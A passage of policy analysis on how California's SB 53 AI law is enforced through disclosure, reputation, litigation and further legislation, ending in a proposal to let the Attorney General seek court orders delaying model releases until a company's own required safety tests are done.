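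Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the law was never meant to rely on the fine alone. Disclosure can also harm a company's reputation, help people sue it and give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules. Events in 2026 give each part of this reply some support.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. The pause probably cost more than any fine under SB 53, though no regulator had penalised OpenAI. But the pressure came from a public attack that Hugging Face had noticed. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose anything, and reputation is a weaker restraint when a failure stays inside the company.

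Liability may prove more powerful, since a court can order a company to change its practices. Bonta's suit will test this. Further legislation has also become more likely, and OpenAI itself is asking for some of it. But it probably won't take effect before 2028, and developers will release many more models before then.

All three also depend on learning from a failure. That is acceptable when people can contain the failure, as they did in July 2026, but not when the first serious failure could be permanent. A regulator needs to be able to stop a release before such a failure happens.

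California could add a limited version of this power by letting the Attorney General ask a court to delay a release until the company has completed the tests and documents its own framework requires. The state would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a judge could check whether the company has run a test far more easily than whether a model is safe. The Unfair Competition Law may already allow such an order, because violating the framework is unlawful, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.
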